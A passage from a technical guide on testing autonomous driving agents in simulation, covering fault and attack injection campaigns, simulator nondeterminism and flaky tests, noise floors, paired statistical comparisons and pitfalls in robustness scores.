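W is a group's share of all possible faults, and p is the failure rate in its sample. In DriveFI, the selected faults make up 0.19% of the total, and 82% of them cause a hazard. Suppose the tester simulates 1,000 of the remaining faults and 2 cause a hazard, a rate of 0.2%. The overall rate would then be about 0.36%, and the search would have missed more than half of the dangerous faults. Two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they would show that the search misses some dangerous faults.

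Weighting results by group works only if the tester knows each group's share and draws at random within every group. It cannot make up for a group with no runs. The bit search by Zhao and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions, because it follows the worst result at each step and never samples the rest. Its accident rate of 85.5% therefore applies only to the bits it found.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use weighting to make random sampling cheaper. For each layer and bit position, they divide the values in the network into ranges where a flip changes the value by a similar amount. They give each range a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of that change, and assign injections in proportion to

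W × √(r × (1 − r))

Ranges that are common or have an uncertain outcome thus get more injections. Suppose 90% of a layer's values have a risk score of 0.02 and 10% have a score of 0.5. The smaller group gets about 28% of the injections. If 1% of the flips in the larger group and 40% of those in the smaller one cause a failure, the correct overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. A tester who simply counted failures across all injections would report about 12%.

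TreeFI needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method for faults in intermediate values, and 11.2 times fewer for faults in weights. Bires and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. In a driving campaign, the outcome also depends on the route and on when the fault is injected, so the reduction could be much smaller.

Weighting also can't account for how often each fault occurs on real roads if nobody has measured it. A rate over all possible faults treats each one as equally likely, but a dirty lens may be far more common than a broken one.

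### Combined disturbances

Testers would save many runs if they could predict the effect of two disturbances together from the effect of each alone. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) studied this for changes in driving conditions. They ran 100 short episodes per configuration in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. The table shows the results for one agent trained only on country roads on dry summer days.

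| Test conditions | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Country road by day, as in training | 100% |
| Country road at night | 92.1% |
| City by day | 60.6% |
| City at night | 84.8% |
| City by day, in rain | 80.7% |
| City by day, in rain, with animals instead of cars | 84.8% |

If the two changes had acted independently, the agent would have completed about 56% of the episodes in the city at night (0.606 × 0.921). It completed 84.8%, more than in the city by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may make important edges stand out. Another possible explanation is that the night drives were recorded on easier streets.

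Their averages over several agents show the same pattern. Moving from country to city and moving from day to night each reduced success by about 31%, but the two together reduced it by only 28.6%. Other combinations were much worse, such as changing from spring to summer and from day to night, which reduced success by 81%. However, only agents trained in spring can face that change, and the spring-trained agent was the weakest of three that Mallak and Maalouf compared, so the season may not be the cause of the larger drop.

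These are changes of scenery and weather, not attacks or faults, but they give no reason to assume that the effects of disturbances add up. To measure the combined effect of two disturbances, testers need four sets of runs on the same configurations: one clean, one with each disturbance alone, and one with both. In CARLA, testers can make this comparison on the same street by day and at night.

Testing every combination is impractical. Four attacks and eleven faults make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. With 20 routes and 10 repeats, the pairs alone would need 21,000 runs, or 1,575 machine-hours. Testers can start with pairs that have a common cause, such as glare affecting both the camera and LiDAR, and choose some of the others at random.

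### Dividing the budget

A campaign needs random runs to estimate failure rates and guided runs to find dangerous cases. The table shows one way to divide the original 9,600 runs. The proportions are a judgement, since none of these studies compares different divisions.

| Part of the campaign | Runs | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of clean runs on 20 routes in 4 weathers, with 10 repeats | 1,600 | 120 |
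| Random faults, about 1,067 each for sensors, hardware and timing | 3,200 | 240 |
| Guided search for harmful attacks and faults | 3,200 | 240 |
| Ten repeats each of up to 80 failures from the search | 800 | 60 |
| Pairs of disturbances | 800 | 60 |

The random runs estimate the failure rate for each of the three fault groups to within about three percentage points. Attacks belong in the guided part because an adversary doesn't choose at random. The random runs should come first because their results can train a predictor like DriveFI's and may reveal weaknesses for the search to explore. If they produce plenty of failures, the tester can shorten the search and use the time for repeats.

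### When to stop

For the random part, testers should fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep checking the results and stop when the failure rate looks low, they will tend to report a rate that is too low. To be able to stop early, they should decide beforehand when to check and what margin they need.

A guided search can stop when it no longer finds new kinds of failure, for example after 300 runs in a row without one. Testers must first define what counts as new, because counting every hazard separately can make a search look productive when it is only repeating known kinds of failure. DriveFI's 460 hazards came from only 68 camera frames, and Jha and colleagues trace the critical frames mainly to a pedestrian coming into view, the car starting to brake, and turns.

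Testers can also end the runs at a given attack strength early. In the 2022 campaign, all 120 runs under the Basic Iterative Method failed. After the first 30, the other 90 would have been more useful at lower strengths.

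## Why the same run can end differently

Two CARLA runs with the same configuration and seed can end differently, one in a crash and the other at the destination. Testers have to know how often this happens before they can blame a crash on an injected fault.

### What a seed leaves open

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but not the order in which the parts of a program use them. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews what can make repeated runs differ in game engines, the video-game software on which CARLA and several other driving simulators run. Game developers care more about speed than exact repetition.

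One possible cause is thread scheduling. A simulator splits its work into threads, and the operating system decides when each one runs. If another program needs the processor, a thread may finish later than it did last time. Suppose two background cars run in separate threads and take their random numbers from one shared sequence. If the threads run in the opposite order, each car gets the number the other got last time, and the traffic changes even though the seed is the same.

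The order of operations also affects the result of arithmetic, because computers round at each step. In the 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make runs differ, because the same sum in the same order gives the same rounding error every time. But a graphics processor works on many numbers at once and may combine them in a different order in each run.

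Games often use a variable time step, which sets the length of each physics step to the time the previous frame took to compute. If that time is 30 milliseconds in one run and 50 in another, a car at 10 m/s moves 30 cm per step in the first run and 50 cm in the second. Rendering can also differ, such as when a surface texture loads late or an image lags behind the physics.

Contact between two bodies then magnifies small differences. A bumper may catch the edge of a parked car in one run and slide past it in the next, and the cars then move off in different directions.

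Finally, the agent itself can add randomness. A language model that samples its words, or a planner that starts from random noise, may choose different paths for the same image. Some attacks are also random. HopSkipJump, for example, tries random changes to the image.

### Deviations between repeated CARLA runs

Chance and colleagues measured how much the positions of road users varied between repeated runs at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6. They used synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds and ran each of six tests 1,000 times. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, with no driving agent. For each road user at each moment, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of position across the runs, and they reported the largest value. They also ran other programs alongside CARLA to load the processors up to 95%.

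| Test | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation before any collision, at 75% load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, with a collision | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

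Collisions caused the most variation between runs. After a car hit the pedestrian, that car's path varied widely, and about five seconds later the other car's path began to vary too, although it had not hit anyone. Without a collision, the deviations stayed under 1 cm until the load rose above about 75%. Giving CARLA priority over other programs removed part of the effect of high load, but tying it to one processor core reduced the variation by only 2%. In preliminary tests, the game engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

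Chance and colleagues therefore advise testers to end a run at the first collision and keep the load at or below 75%. Under these conditions, all six tests met the 1 cm limit, which the researchers chose so that a tester can tell a collision from a near miss.

A low standard deviation can hide rare outliers, however. In the preliminary tests, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. If those three had deviated by exactly 10 cm, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.5 cm. A set of runs can therefore meet the limit and still contain a few in which a near miss becomes a crash. A driving agent may also enlarge the deviations, because it reacts to each slightly different image.

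### Five runs with one seed

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested repeatability with complete driving agents in *Beyond Infraction Scores*. They ran one variant of a scenario five times with the same seed, including two runs from the same command. The five runs produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The motion was identical until a collision, where the physics diverged.

The lower score is 0.60 times the higher one, which matches CARLA's older penalty for hitting a vehicle, so the lower-scoring run probably contained one more such collision. If so, a tiny difference at the first contact would have lowered the score by 21.5 points. Bulat and colleagues don't report how many of the five runs got each score, so we can't tell from the test how often this happens.

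They also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and found that their set-up there was bit-exact, meaning that a repeated simulation gives the same values down to the last bit. Any remaining variation comes from the network that steers the robot. In one group of scenes, the robot met each of eight sufficiently wide gaps five times and attempted the passage in 39 of the 40 runs. The network therefore caused the robot to go ahead four times and hold back once at the same gap.

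The obstacles in these scenes stood still, which makes them easier to reproduce than traffic. Bulat and colleagues also used one version of Isaac Sim on one type of graphics processor, and they never pool results from different versions.

### How often the verdict changes

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the test or the program. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of flakiness. They run a test n times and record a measure f each time, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. Soft flakiness is the spread of the results:

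soft flakiness = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

A test is hard flaky if some results pass the threshold and others fail it. If the smallest distance is 0.4, 0.1 and 0 m in three runs, the soft flakiness is 0.4 m. The test is also hard flaky, because only the third run contains a collision.

Amini and colleagues examined five combinations of a driving system and a simulator, three in CARLA and two in BeamNG. Depending on the combination, 4% to 68% of the tests showed notable soft flakiness, and 1% to 74% were hard flaky. The lowest rates came from a combination that tested only lane keeping. In CARLA, Pylot, a driving system with separate modules, had considerably fewer flaky tests than TransFuser, an end-to-end agent. Some repeated runs looked physically implausible. In one, a car with a simple PID-based driver left the road, entered a parking lot and hit a building, although it had driven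 normally in another run of the same test.

Amini and colleagues also compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The repeated version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. Some increase is inevitable, since a test that fails 5% of the time has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten runs. Testers must therefore repeat clean and injected runs equally often. If they run each clean configuration once and each injected one ten times, and count a configuration as failed when any run fails, a harmless injection will appear to cause failures.

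*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports ten runs of TransFuser++, a newer CARLA agent, on each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA 0.9.15. On 96 routes (43.6%), the number of infractions of at least one kind changed between runs, and 46 of these routes had three or more different results. In one scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead of the agent and cut in, which led to a severe crash and a failed run. In other runs, that car stayed behind, and the agent finished the route after a milder collision.

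This count includes routes that the agent failed every time but with different numbers of infractions, so the share of routes that switched between pass and fail may be lower. Failures to keep up a minimum speed and collisions with vehicles varied most. Red-light violations hardly varied, perhaps partly because few routes gave the agent a chance to commit one.

Osikowicz and colleagues also found that, on 217 of the 220 routes, two runs first differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, long before most collisions. They attribute this to the way CARLA starts a scenario. But the runs by Bulat and colleagues matched until contact. The results may differ because the two set-ups start the traffic differently, or because the researchers compared different data. Osikowicz and colleagues included camera images and LiDAR points, which can differ even when the cars move identically. Ending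 every run at the first collision may be enough to make runs repeatable in one laboratory but not in another, so testers need to check their own set-up.

In MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues found only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000. They used a different agent and simpler traffic there, so we can't attribute the difference between the two rates to the simulators alone.

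### Disagreement between simulators

A failure that repeats every time in one simulator may not occur in another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. On a 70 m road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

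When a search used only one simulator, on average 47% of the failures it found were reproduced across simulators. Sorokin and colleagues raised this share to 70% with a search that runs every road in more than one simulator and favours roads on which the results agree. An older method, which searches in each simulator separately and then merges the results, reached 65%.

A failure that appears in two simulators is less likely to be a simulator error, but both simulators can share the same unrealistic simplification. A failure in only one simulator can still reveal a real weakness if that simulator models, say, low sunlight better than the others. Testing CARLA agents in a second simulator also takes a lot of work. Osikowicz and colleagues didn't run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive because its sensors, data formats and interfaces would have needed substantial adaptation. A tester with only CARLA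 results should describe any failures as failures in CARLA.

### Settings that reduce the variation

Testers can remove some of the variation before they measure the rest.

| Control | Cost | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous mode | Runs take longer with a slow agent, and the agent's computing delay disappears from the test | The order of work inside the simulator and on the graphics processor |
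| Fixed time step, such as 0.05 seconds | A shorter step needs more computation | Differences in physics after contact |
| Separate seeds for traffic, agent and attack | Changes to the agent's or attack's code | The order in which threads use the random numbers |
| One type of machine, with logged versions of all software | Testers can't spread runs over whatever machines are free | Differences between repeats on the same machine |
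| Processor load of 75% or less | Fewer simulators can run side by side | Rare outliers, and differences after contact |
| End of run at the first collision | Later infractions and recoveries go unrecorded | Differences that arise before the collision |

Synchronous mode can be slow with large models. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured prediction times for Alpamayo R1 that started at about 8 seconds. If an agent takes that long for each prediction and makes one every half second of simulated time, a one-minute drive takes at least 16 minutes to run.

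Separate seeds for the attack and the traffic matter most in injected runs. If an attack takes its random numbers from the traffic's sequence, every later number shifts, and the injected run has different traffic from the clean one. The log should record the versions of CARLA and its game engine, the agent's weights, the graphics driver, the exact command and the processor load during the run. It should also record every car's position at each step, so that testers can find when two runs first differ.

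The 75% limit comes from a single computer. Testers can find the limit for their own machine by repeating a few clean runs while they raise the load. Running three simulators instead of four to stay under the limit makes the campaign take a third longer. Testers can also save the results up to the first collision and let the car drive on instead of ending the run, which keeps the full driving score available.

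### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between two sets of clean runs of the same configurations. The plan for 9,600 runs already contains two such sets, each with 800 runs. Testers should use a different seed for each of a configuration's ten repeats and reuse the same ten seeds in the second set, which gives 800 pairs of runs that ought to be identical.

For each pair, D is the result in the first set minus the result in the second. If the measure is route completion, D is 1 when only the first run finished, −1 when only the second did, and 0 when both ended alike. If chance alone decides which run of a pair does better, and the pairs are independent, the averages of the two sets will differ by less than about

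1.96 × √(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²) / n

in 95% of cases, where n is the number of pairs.

Suppose 33 of the 800 pairs finished only in the first set and 27 only in the second. The completion rates then differ by 6 runs, or 0.75 percentage points. Another two sets could differ more by chance, and the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √60 / 800, or about 1.9 points. A fault that lowers the completion rate by 1 point would be indistinguishable from this noise. Single drives are much less stable than the average, since 60 of the 800 pairs (7.5%) ended differently with nothing injected. One clean drive and one injected drive that crashed are therefore very weak evidence that the fault caused the crash. The formula also works for the driving score, with D as the difference in points.

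If all the pairs are identical, the repeats add no information about how the agent drives, so ten identical runs count as one. The tester should then use the remaining runs for new seeds.

Running the second clean set takes 60 machine-hours. It measures how much the results vary but doesn't identify the cause, and testers have to measure again after changing the agent, the simulator or the hardware. The result applies only to the campaign as a whole, since a single route has far fewer pairs.

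### Rerunning and shortening failures

The plan also allows ten reruns for each failure that testers select from the guided search. They should leave the original run out of the repeat rate, since they selected it for having failed. Ten reruns give only a rough rate. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. In that case, testers should keep the failure in the records with its rate of 0 out of 10 rather than delete it as a glitch.

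Rerunning only the failures can also bias the results. If testers discard failures that don't repeat but never recheck the passes, the failure rate can only go down. They can avoid this by rerunning a random sample of the passes.

Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to identify flaky tests after a single run, which could show testers where to concentrate reruns. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96% on three set-ups. F1 combines the share of flaky tests a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The study left out TransFuser because the runs would have taken too long, so it is unclear how well the method works for an end-to-end agent.

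A failure that repeats in every run may still come from the scene rather than the agent. Bulat and colleagues excluded one of their scenes from all scores because a vending machine beside the road tipped over in every run before any car arrived. A brief look at the recording can reveal such errors.

Once a failure proves repeatable, engineers want the shortest run that still produces it. Delta debugging finds one by removing parts of a failing test and keeping each shorter version that still fails. The standard method runs each version only once, so with a flaky simulator it may reject a valid shorter version because the failure happened not to occur that time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) instead runs each shorter version several times, groups similar failures and compares them statistically with the original ones.

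These repeats make the search slow. Valle and colleagues save time by trying several reductions provisionally and running the full statistical check only when necessary. Another version of their method starts the shortened test from a stable state of the simulated environment.

In tests on a lift control system and a small mobile robot driven by a neural network, shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because they contained fewer unrelated events that could change how the run unfolded. For a driving agent, shortening could mean starting a few seconds before the crash and removing cars that play no part in it. This work doesn't show that the same gain occurs in CARLA, where starting a new scenario may itself introduce differences. A shortened test is also a new configuration, so its failure rate helps with debugging but can't replace the rate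 on the original route.

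## Comparing injected runs with clean runs

Once testers know the noise floor, they can judge whether a difference between injected and clean runs is larger than chance would produce.

### The matched design

In a matched design, every injected run has a clean counterpart with the same route, weather, traffic, seed, agent, software and type of machine. Both sets of runs have the same number of repeats and the same rules for ending and scoring a run. *ICR-Drive* (2026) applies this design to agents that follow written instructions. It runs each CARLA route with a baseline instruction and then with altered ones, keeping the map, weather, traffic density and seed fixed. It calculates the change in score for each route, then averages the changes.

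Matching removes differences between routes from the comparison. Suppose an agent scores 95 on an easy route and 45 on a hard one, and a fault lowers these scores to 85 and 35. Comparing each pair shows a drop of exactly 10 points on both routes. A tester who compared only the averages would have to treat the 50-point gap between the routes as noise.

The clean runs should also use the agent with the injection code installed, but with the injection strength set to zero. The code may convert the image to another number format or slow the agent down, and if the clean runs used an unmodified agent, these side effects would look like part of the attack. Testers should alternate clean and injected runs, because a device driver update made after all the clean runs would affect only the injected ones.

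If either the injected run or its clean counterpart is missing, testers have to drop the other from the comparison too. *WZPlanner* (2026) compares four driving methods in work zones on 228 scheduled CARLA routes, of which 211 had valid results for all four. A run that ends because the agent got stuck, left its route or hit something counts as a result. A run is repeated, with the same configuration and seed, only if the simulator or harness failed. Without this rule, testers could discard the runs in which an attack did the most harm.

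### Intervals for the 2022 results

The results of the 2022 campaign show how much a comparison of completion rates can establish. If p₁ is the rate in n₁ clean runs and p₂ the rate in n₂ injected runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The agent completed 96 of 120 clean runs (80%) and 62 of 120 runs under the HopSkipJump attack (51.7%). The completion rate fell by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11.5, so the true fall is probably between 17 and 40 points. The attack clearly did harm in these runs, but the high estimate of its effect is more than twice the low one.

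Under Spatial Transformation, with 97 completed runs, the interval extends from a 9-point fall to an 11-point rise, so the attack may still do harm. Testers who want to claim that a disturbance is harmless should decide beforehand how large a fall they would tolerate, then check that the interval includes no larger fall. At a completion rate of 80%, they would need about 1,370 injected runs and as many clean runs to reduce the margin of error to 3 points.

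The formula fails when every run ends the same way. The agent completed none of its 120 runs under the Basic Iterative Method, so p₂(1 − p₂) is 0 and the formula treats that rate as certain. For such cases, there is an exact limit. If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

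| Runs without the event | Upper limit for its true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is close enough, so the true completion rate under the Basic Iterative Method could be as high as about 2.5%.

The limit is much less informative for the fault runs. Piazzesi and colleagues injected random weight faults in two ranges of values and four configurations, with five runs each. The agent had no collision in four of these eight sets, but each of those four is still compatible with a fault that causes a crash in 45% of drives. Several sets with neuron faults ended in five collisions out of five, which by the same calculation implies a true collision rate of at least 55%.

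### Repeats on one seed

All these intervals assume independent runs, but the 2022 runs were not. Piazzesi and colleagues used one seed throughout, so vehicles and pedestrians started in the same places each time. The table shows how many of the 30 runs in each configuration the agent completed. The agent was trained in Town01.

| Configuration | Clean | HopSkipJump | Spatial Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
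| Town01, one right turn | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Town02, one right turn | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Town01, several turns | 28 | 16 | 26 |
| Town02, several turns | 15 | 4 | 17 |

HopSkipJump had no effect on completions in the first configuration but lowered them by 37 to 40 points in the other three, so the average fall of 28 points does not match the result in any of them.

Thirty repeats from one seed show how often the same situation ends differently, but not what would happen if a pedestrian started on the other side of the street.

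To generalize to other configurations of this kind, a tester has to treat each configuration as one observation. The four falls under HopSkipJump are 0, 37, 40 and 37 points, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 19. With only four values, the multiplier in a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18, and the margin is 3.18 × 19 / √4, or about 30 points. The interval runs from a 2-point rise to a 58-point fall, so even with 240 runs, the tester cannot rule out that HopSkipJump makes no difference on average across such configurations. The intervals for the other two harmful attacks exclude zero, with lower limits for the average fall of 48 points under the Basic Iterative Method and 30 under NewtonFool.

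Even this calculation overstates how much the runs show, because the four configurations are not a random sample from a larger set. A tester with 120 runs would learn more by running 60 combinations of route and seed twice each than by running four combinations 30 times each.

Counts taken within a run have the same problem. *MOVER* (2026) compares versions of a planner on recorded drives and checks each planned path for a collision at three future times, which gives 15,357 checks per version. One version had 18 collisions and another had 29. If all the checks were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that, as *MOVER* points out, because a single path can collide at several of the three times, and consecutive paths come from the same scene, so one difficult scene can produce many of the collisions.

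*Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether agents obey instructions, uses the matched pair as its unit of analysis. It groups different wordings of an instruction and repeated attempts within their pair, and never counts a retry as an additional scene. The equivalent unit in a fault campaign is a configuration together with its clean and injected runs.

### Paired tests

When every repeat has its own seed, testers can also pair individual clean and injected runs. With ten different seeds per configuration, the clean and injected runs that share a seed start from the same traffic. Runs in the 2022 campaign could not be paired this way, because a clean run had no more in common with one injected run of its configuration than with any other.

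Suppose an agent drives 800 such pairs and completes 720 clean runs (90%) and 696 injected ones (87%). If the tester ignores the pairs, the margin is 3.1 points, so the fall of 3 points could just be chance. Now suppose that in 48 pairs only the clean run finished, in 24 only the injected run did, and in the other 728 both ended alike. The margin then follows from the formula for the noise floor:

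1.96 × √(48 + 24) / 800 = 2.1 points

The fall is between about 1 and 5 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation. McNemar's test, which uses the same information, excludes the 728 pairs that agree and treats the other 72 as coin flips, because if the fault were harmless, either run of a pair would be equally likely to be the one that finishes. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 24 would occur in fewer than 1% of series of 72 flips.

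Pairing can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If two clean runs with the same seed end differently in 7.5% of pairs, a 3-point margin requires about 320 pairs, compared with 1,370 runs on each side without pairing. This reduction disappears if the seed hardly affects how a run ends. Testers can check this with their two clean sets.

Pairs from the same route are still not fully independent, because a feature such as a narrow bridge affects all of them. The tester can average the differences on each route and then bootstrap those averages. For a campaign with 20 routes, the program draws 20 routes at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their average difference. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares driving planners with two bootstraps,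 one that resamples scenes and one that resamples whole recorded drives. If an effect depends on a few drives, the interval from resampling drives will be wider.

Testers who train an agent several times can calculate an interval across the trained versions. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) does this with 60 episodes per version in each test town, and describes the result as the variability due to training. The interval indicates whether the next training run would produce an equally good agent. The variation between routes and seeds matters more to a tester judging one finished agent.

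### Correcting for many comparisons

A campaign with four attacks and eleven faults involves at least fifteen comparisons. If none of the injections had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

Mallak and Maalouf used the same routes and seeds for all agents, ran paired tests on the matched episodes and applied the Holm correction to the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

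Suppose four attacks give p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two p-values are below their limits, so those attacks count as harmful. The third is above its limit, so the procedure stops there. Without the correction, the third attack would also have counted as harmful.

The tester has to list the comparisons before seeing the results, as Zhu and colleagues did with their fixed groups of tests. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to drop the faults that had no effect and correct for fewer comparisons.

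The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real effects harder to detect. In a safety test, missing a fault may be worse than raising a false alarm. Testers can therefore list every fault whose uncorrected result looks suspicious, mark those that remain significant after the correction, and run more tests on the rest.

### Red lights and exposure

In many campaigns a crash ends the run, so an agent that crashes early has fewer chances to do anything else wrong. Piazzesi and colleagues recorded how many red lights the car met and how many it ran.

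| Condition | Red lights met | Ignored | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 417 | 28 | 7% |
| Spatial Transformation | 420 | 26 | 6% |
| HopSkipJump | 339 | 162 | 48% |
| NewtonFool | 227 | 156 | 69% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 0 | – |

The car ignored a much larger share of the lights it met under NewtonFool than under HopSkipJump. It committed slightly fewer violations under NewtonFool because it met a third fewer lights. The Basic Iterative Method caused no violations because the car never reached a light. Its violation rate is therefore unknown, and a program that records 0/0 as zero would rank it as the safest condition in the table.

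Each kind of violation needs its own exposure, which is the number of opportunities the car had to commit it. For running red lights, this is the number of lights the car met. Distance is more suitable for lane departures, which *Dreaming Across Towns* counts per kilometre. For failures to yield, testers can count the encounters in which the car had to yield.

A rate can still mislead if the runs cover different parts of the route. A car that crashes after 100 m has reached only the traffic lights near the start, which may be easier or harder than the later ones. For paired runs, testers can also compare violations over the distance both cars covered. If the clean car drove 800 m and the injected one crashed after 300 m, testers count violations in both runs up to 300 m and report the crash separately.

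### Absolute and relative losses

Testers can state a loss in percentage points or relative to the clean result, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Under HopSkipJump, the agent lost 11 completed runs of 30 in both Town02 configurations:

| | Town02, one right turn | Town02, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 26 → 15 | 15 → 4 |
| Loss in percentage points | 37 | 37 |
| Loss relative to clean completions | 42% | 73% |
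| Failures compared with clean | × 3.75 | × 1.73 |
| Odds of completion divided by | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the same 11 runs, the attack did more harm on the harder route when measured by the relative loss of completions, but more on the easier route when measured by the relative increase in failures. A ratio of failures makes a weak agent look robust because the agent already fails often without any disturbance.

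Liao and colleagues use ratios of this kind to score the robustness of driving models. For collisions, their score is

score = (collision rate with disturbance / clean collision rate) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

A score of 100% means no change, and lower is better. When Liao and colleagues darkened the images, the collision rate of UniAD, a model without language input, rose from 0.13% to 0.35%, for a score of 269%. OpenEMMA's rate fell from 0.58% to 0.55%, for a score of 96%, but it still collided about one and a half times as often as UniAD on the darkened images. They attribute OpenEMMA's low score to its high collision rate in clean runs.

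The second factor in the formula penalises invalid outputs too weakly. Under malicious text, invalid outputs added a penalty of 51% for the paper's own model, RoboDriveVLM, but its collision rate in the remaining frames fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, which cancelled out the penalty. The score was 101%, practically unchanged, although the model had stopped working in half of all frames. DriveVLM's score even improved to 83% under the same attack. Testers can avoid this by reporting invalid outputs as a separate failure rate or by counting each one as a failed frame.

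### Route pairs in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* provides a larger set of matched results. It ran seven learned agents with three seeds on 100 pairs of CARLA routes, which average 219 m. The table shows the success rate on the ordinary routes and on the matching routes that contain something unfamiliar.

| Agent | Ordinary | Unfamiliar | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
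| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |

The success rate falls by an average of 22.8% in relative terms and 15 percentage points in absolute terms. TCP and HiP-AD have almost the same relative loss, although HiP-AD loses nearly twice as many routes.

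TCP's driving score is so low on the ordinary routes that it has little room to fall. It drops by 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, while PlanT 2.0 loses 16.5% but still scores 73.3 on the unfamiliar routes. These percentages alone would make TCP look even more robust, and by far the most robust of the seven agents. Some weak agents even seem to improve. On routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, UniAD's combined measure of driving score and success rises by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. A table of losses should therefore always include the clean and the injected values.

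The averages also don't show which pairs caused the loss. In one group of pairs, the unfamiliar route lacks parts of a construction site. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, fell from 100 to 0 on the combined measure when the traffic cones were missing and only the large warning sign remained. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. Because the rest of the scene stayed the same, *Fail2Drive* can trace each failure to one cue the agent had relied on. Fault campaigns can use single pairs in the same way to find out what an agent needs to see.

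Some of the pairs change both the objects on the road and the driving task. In the routes with a completely blocked road, the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear, while the ordinary counterpart is an empty road. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data lost only 1.8% of its success rate over all pairs, so the routes are solvable. Still, a large loss on the blocked roads may mean that the agent never learned to wait, rather than that the new object confused it. A fault campaign has the same problem if the injection changes what the car ought to do.

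### What the driving score leaves out

Even a perfectly matched comparison misses harm that the measure doesn't record. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the original score of NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark, which gives no weight to driving direction. They built 42 pairs of planned paths with the same speeds and nearly equal progress, one in the correct lane and one shifted into an oncoming lane. None of the paths left the road or caused an at-fault collision. The shifted paths covered an average of 8.8 m in the wrong direction, but the mean scores differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison using this score could therefore miss a fault that pushed the car into the oncoming lane when there was no oncoming traffic.

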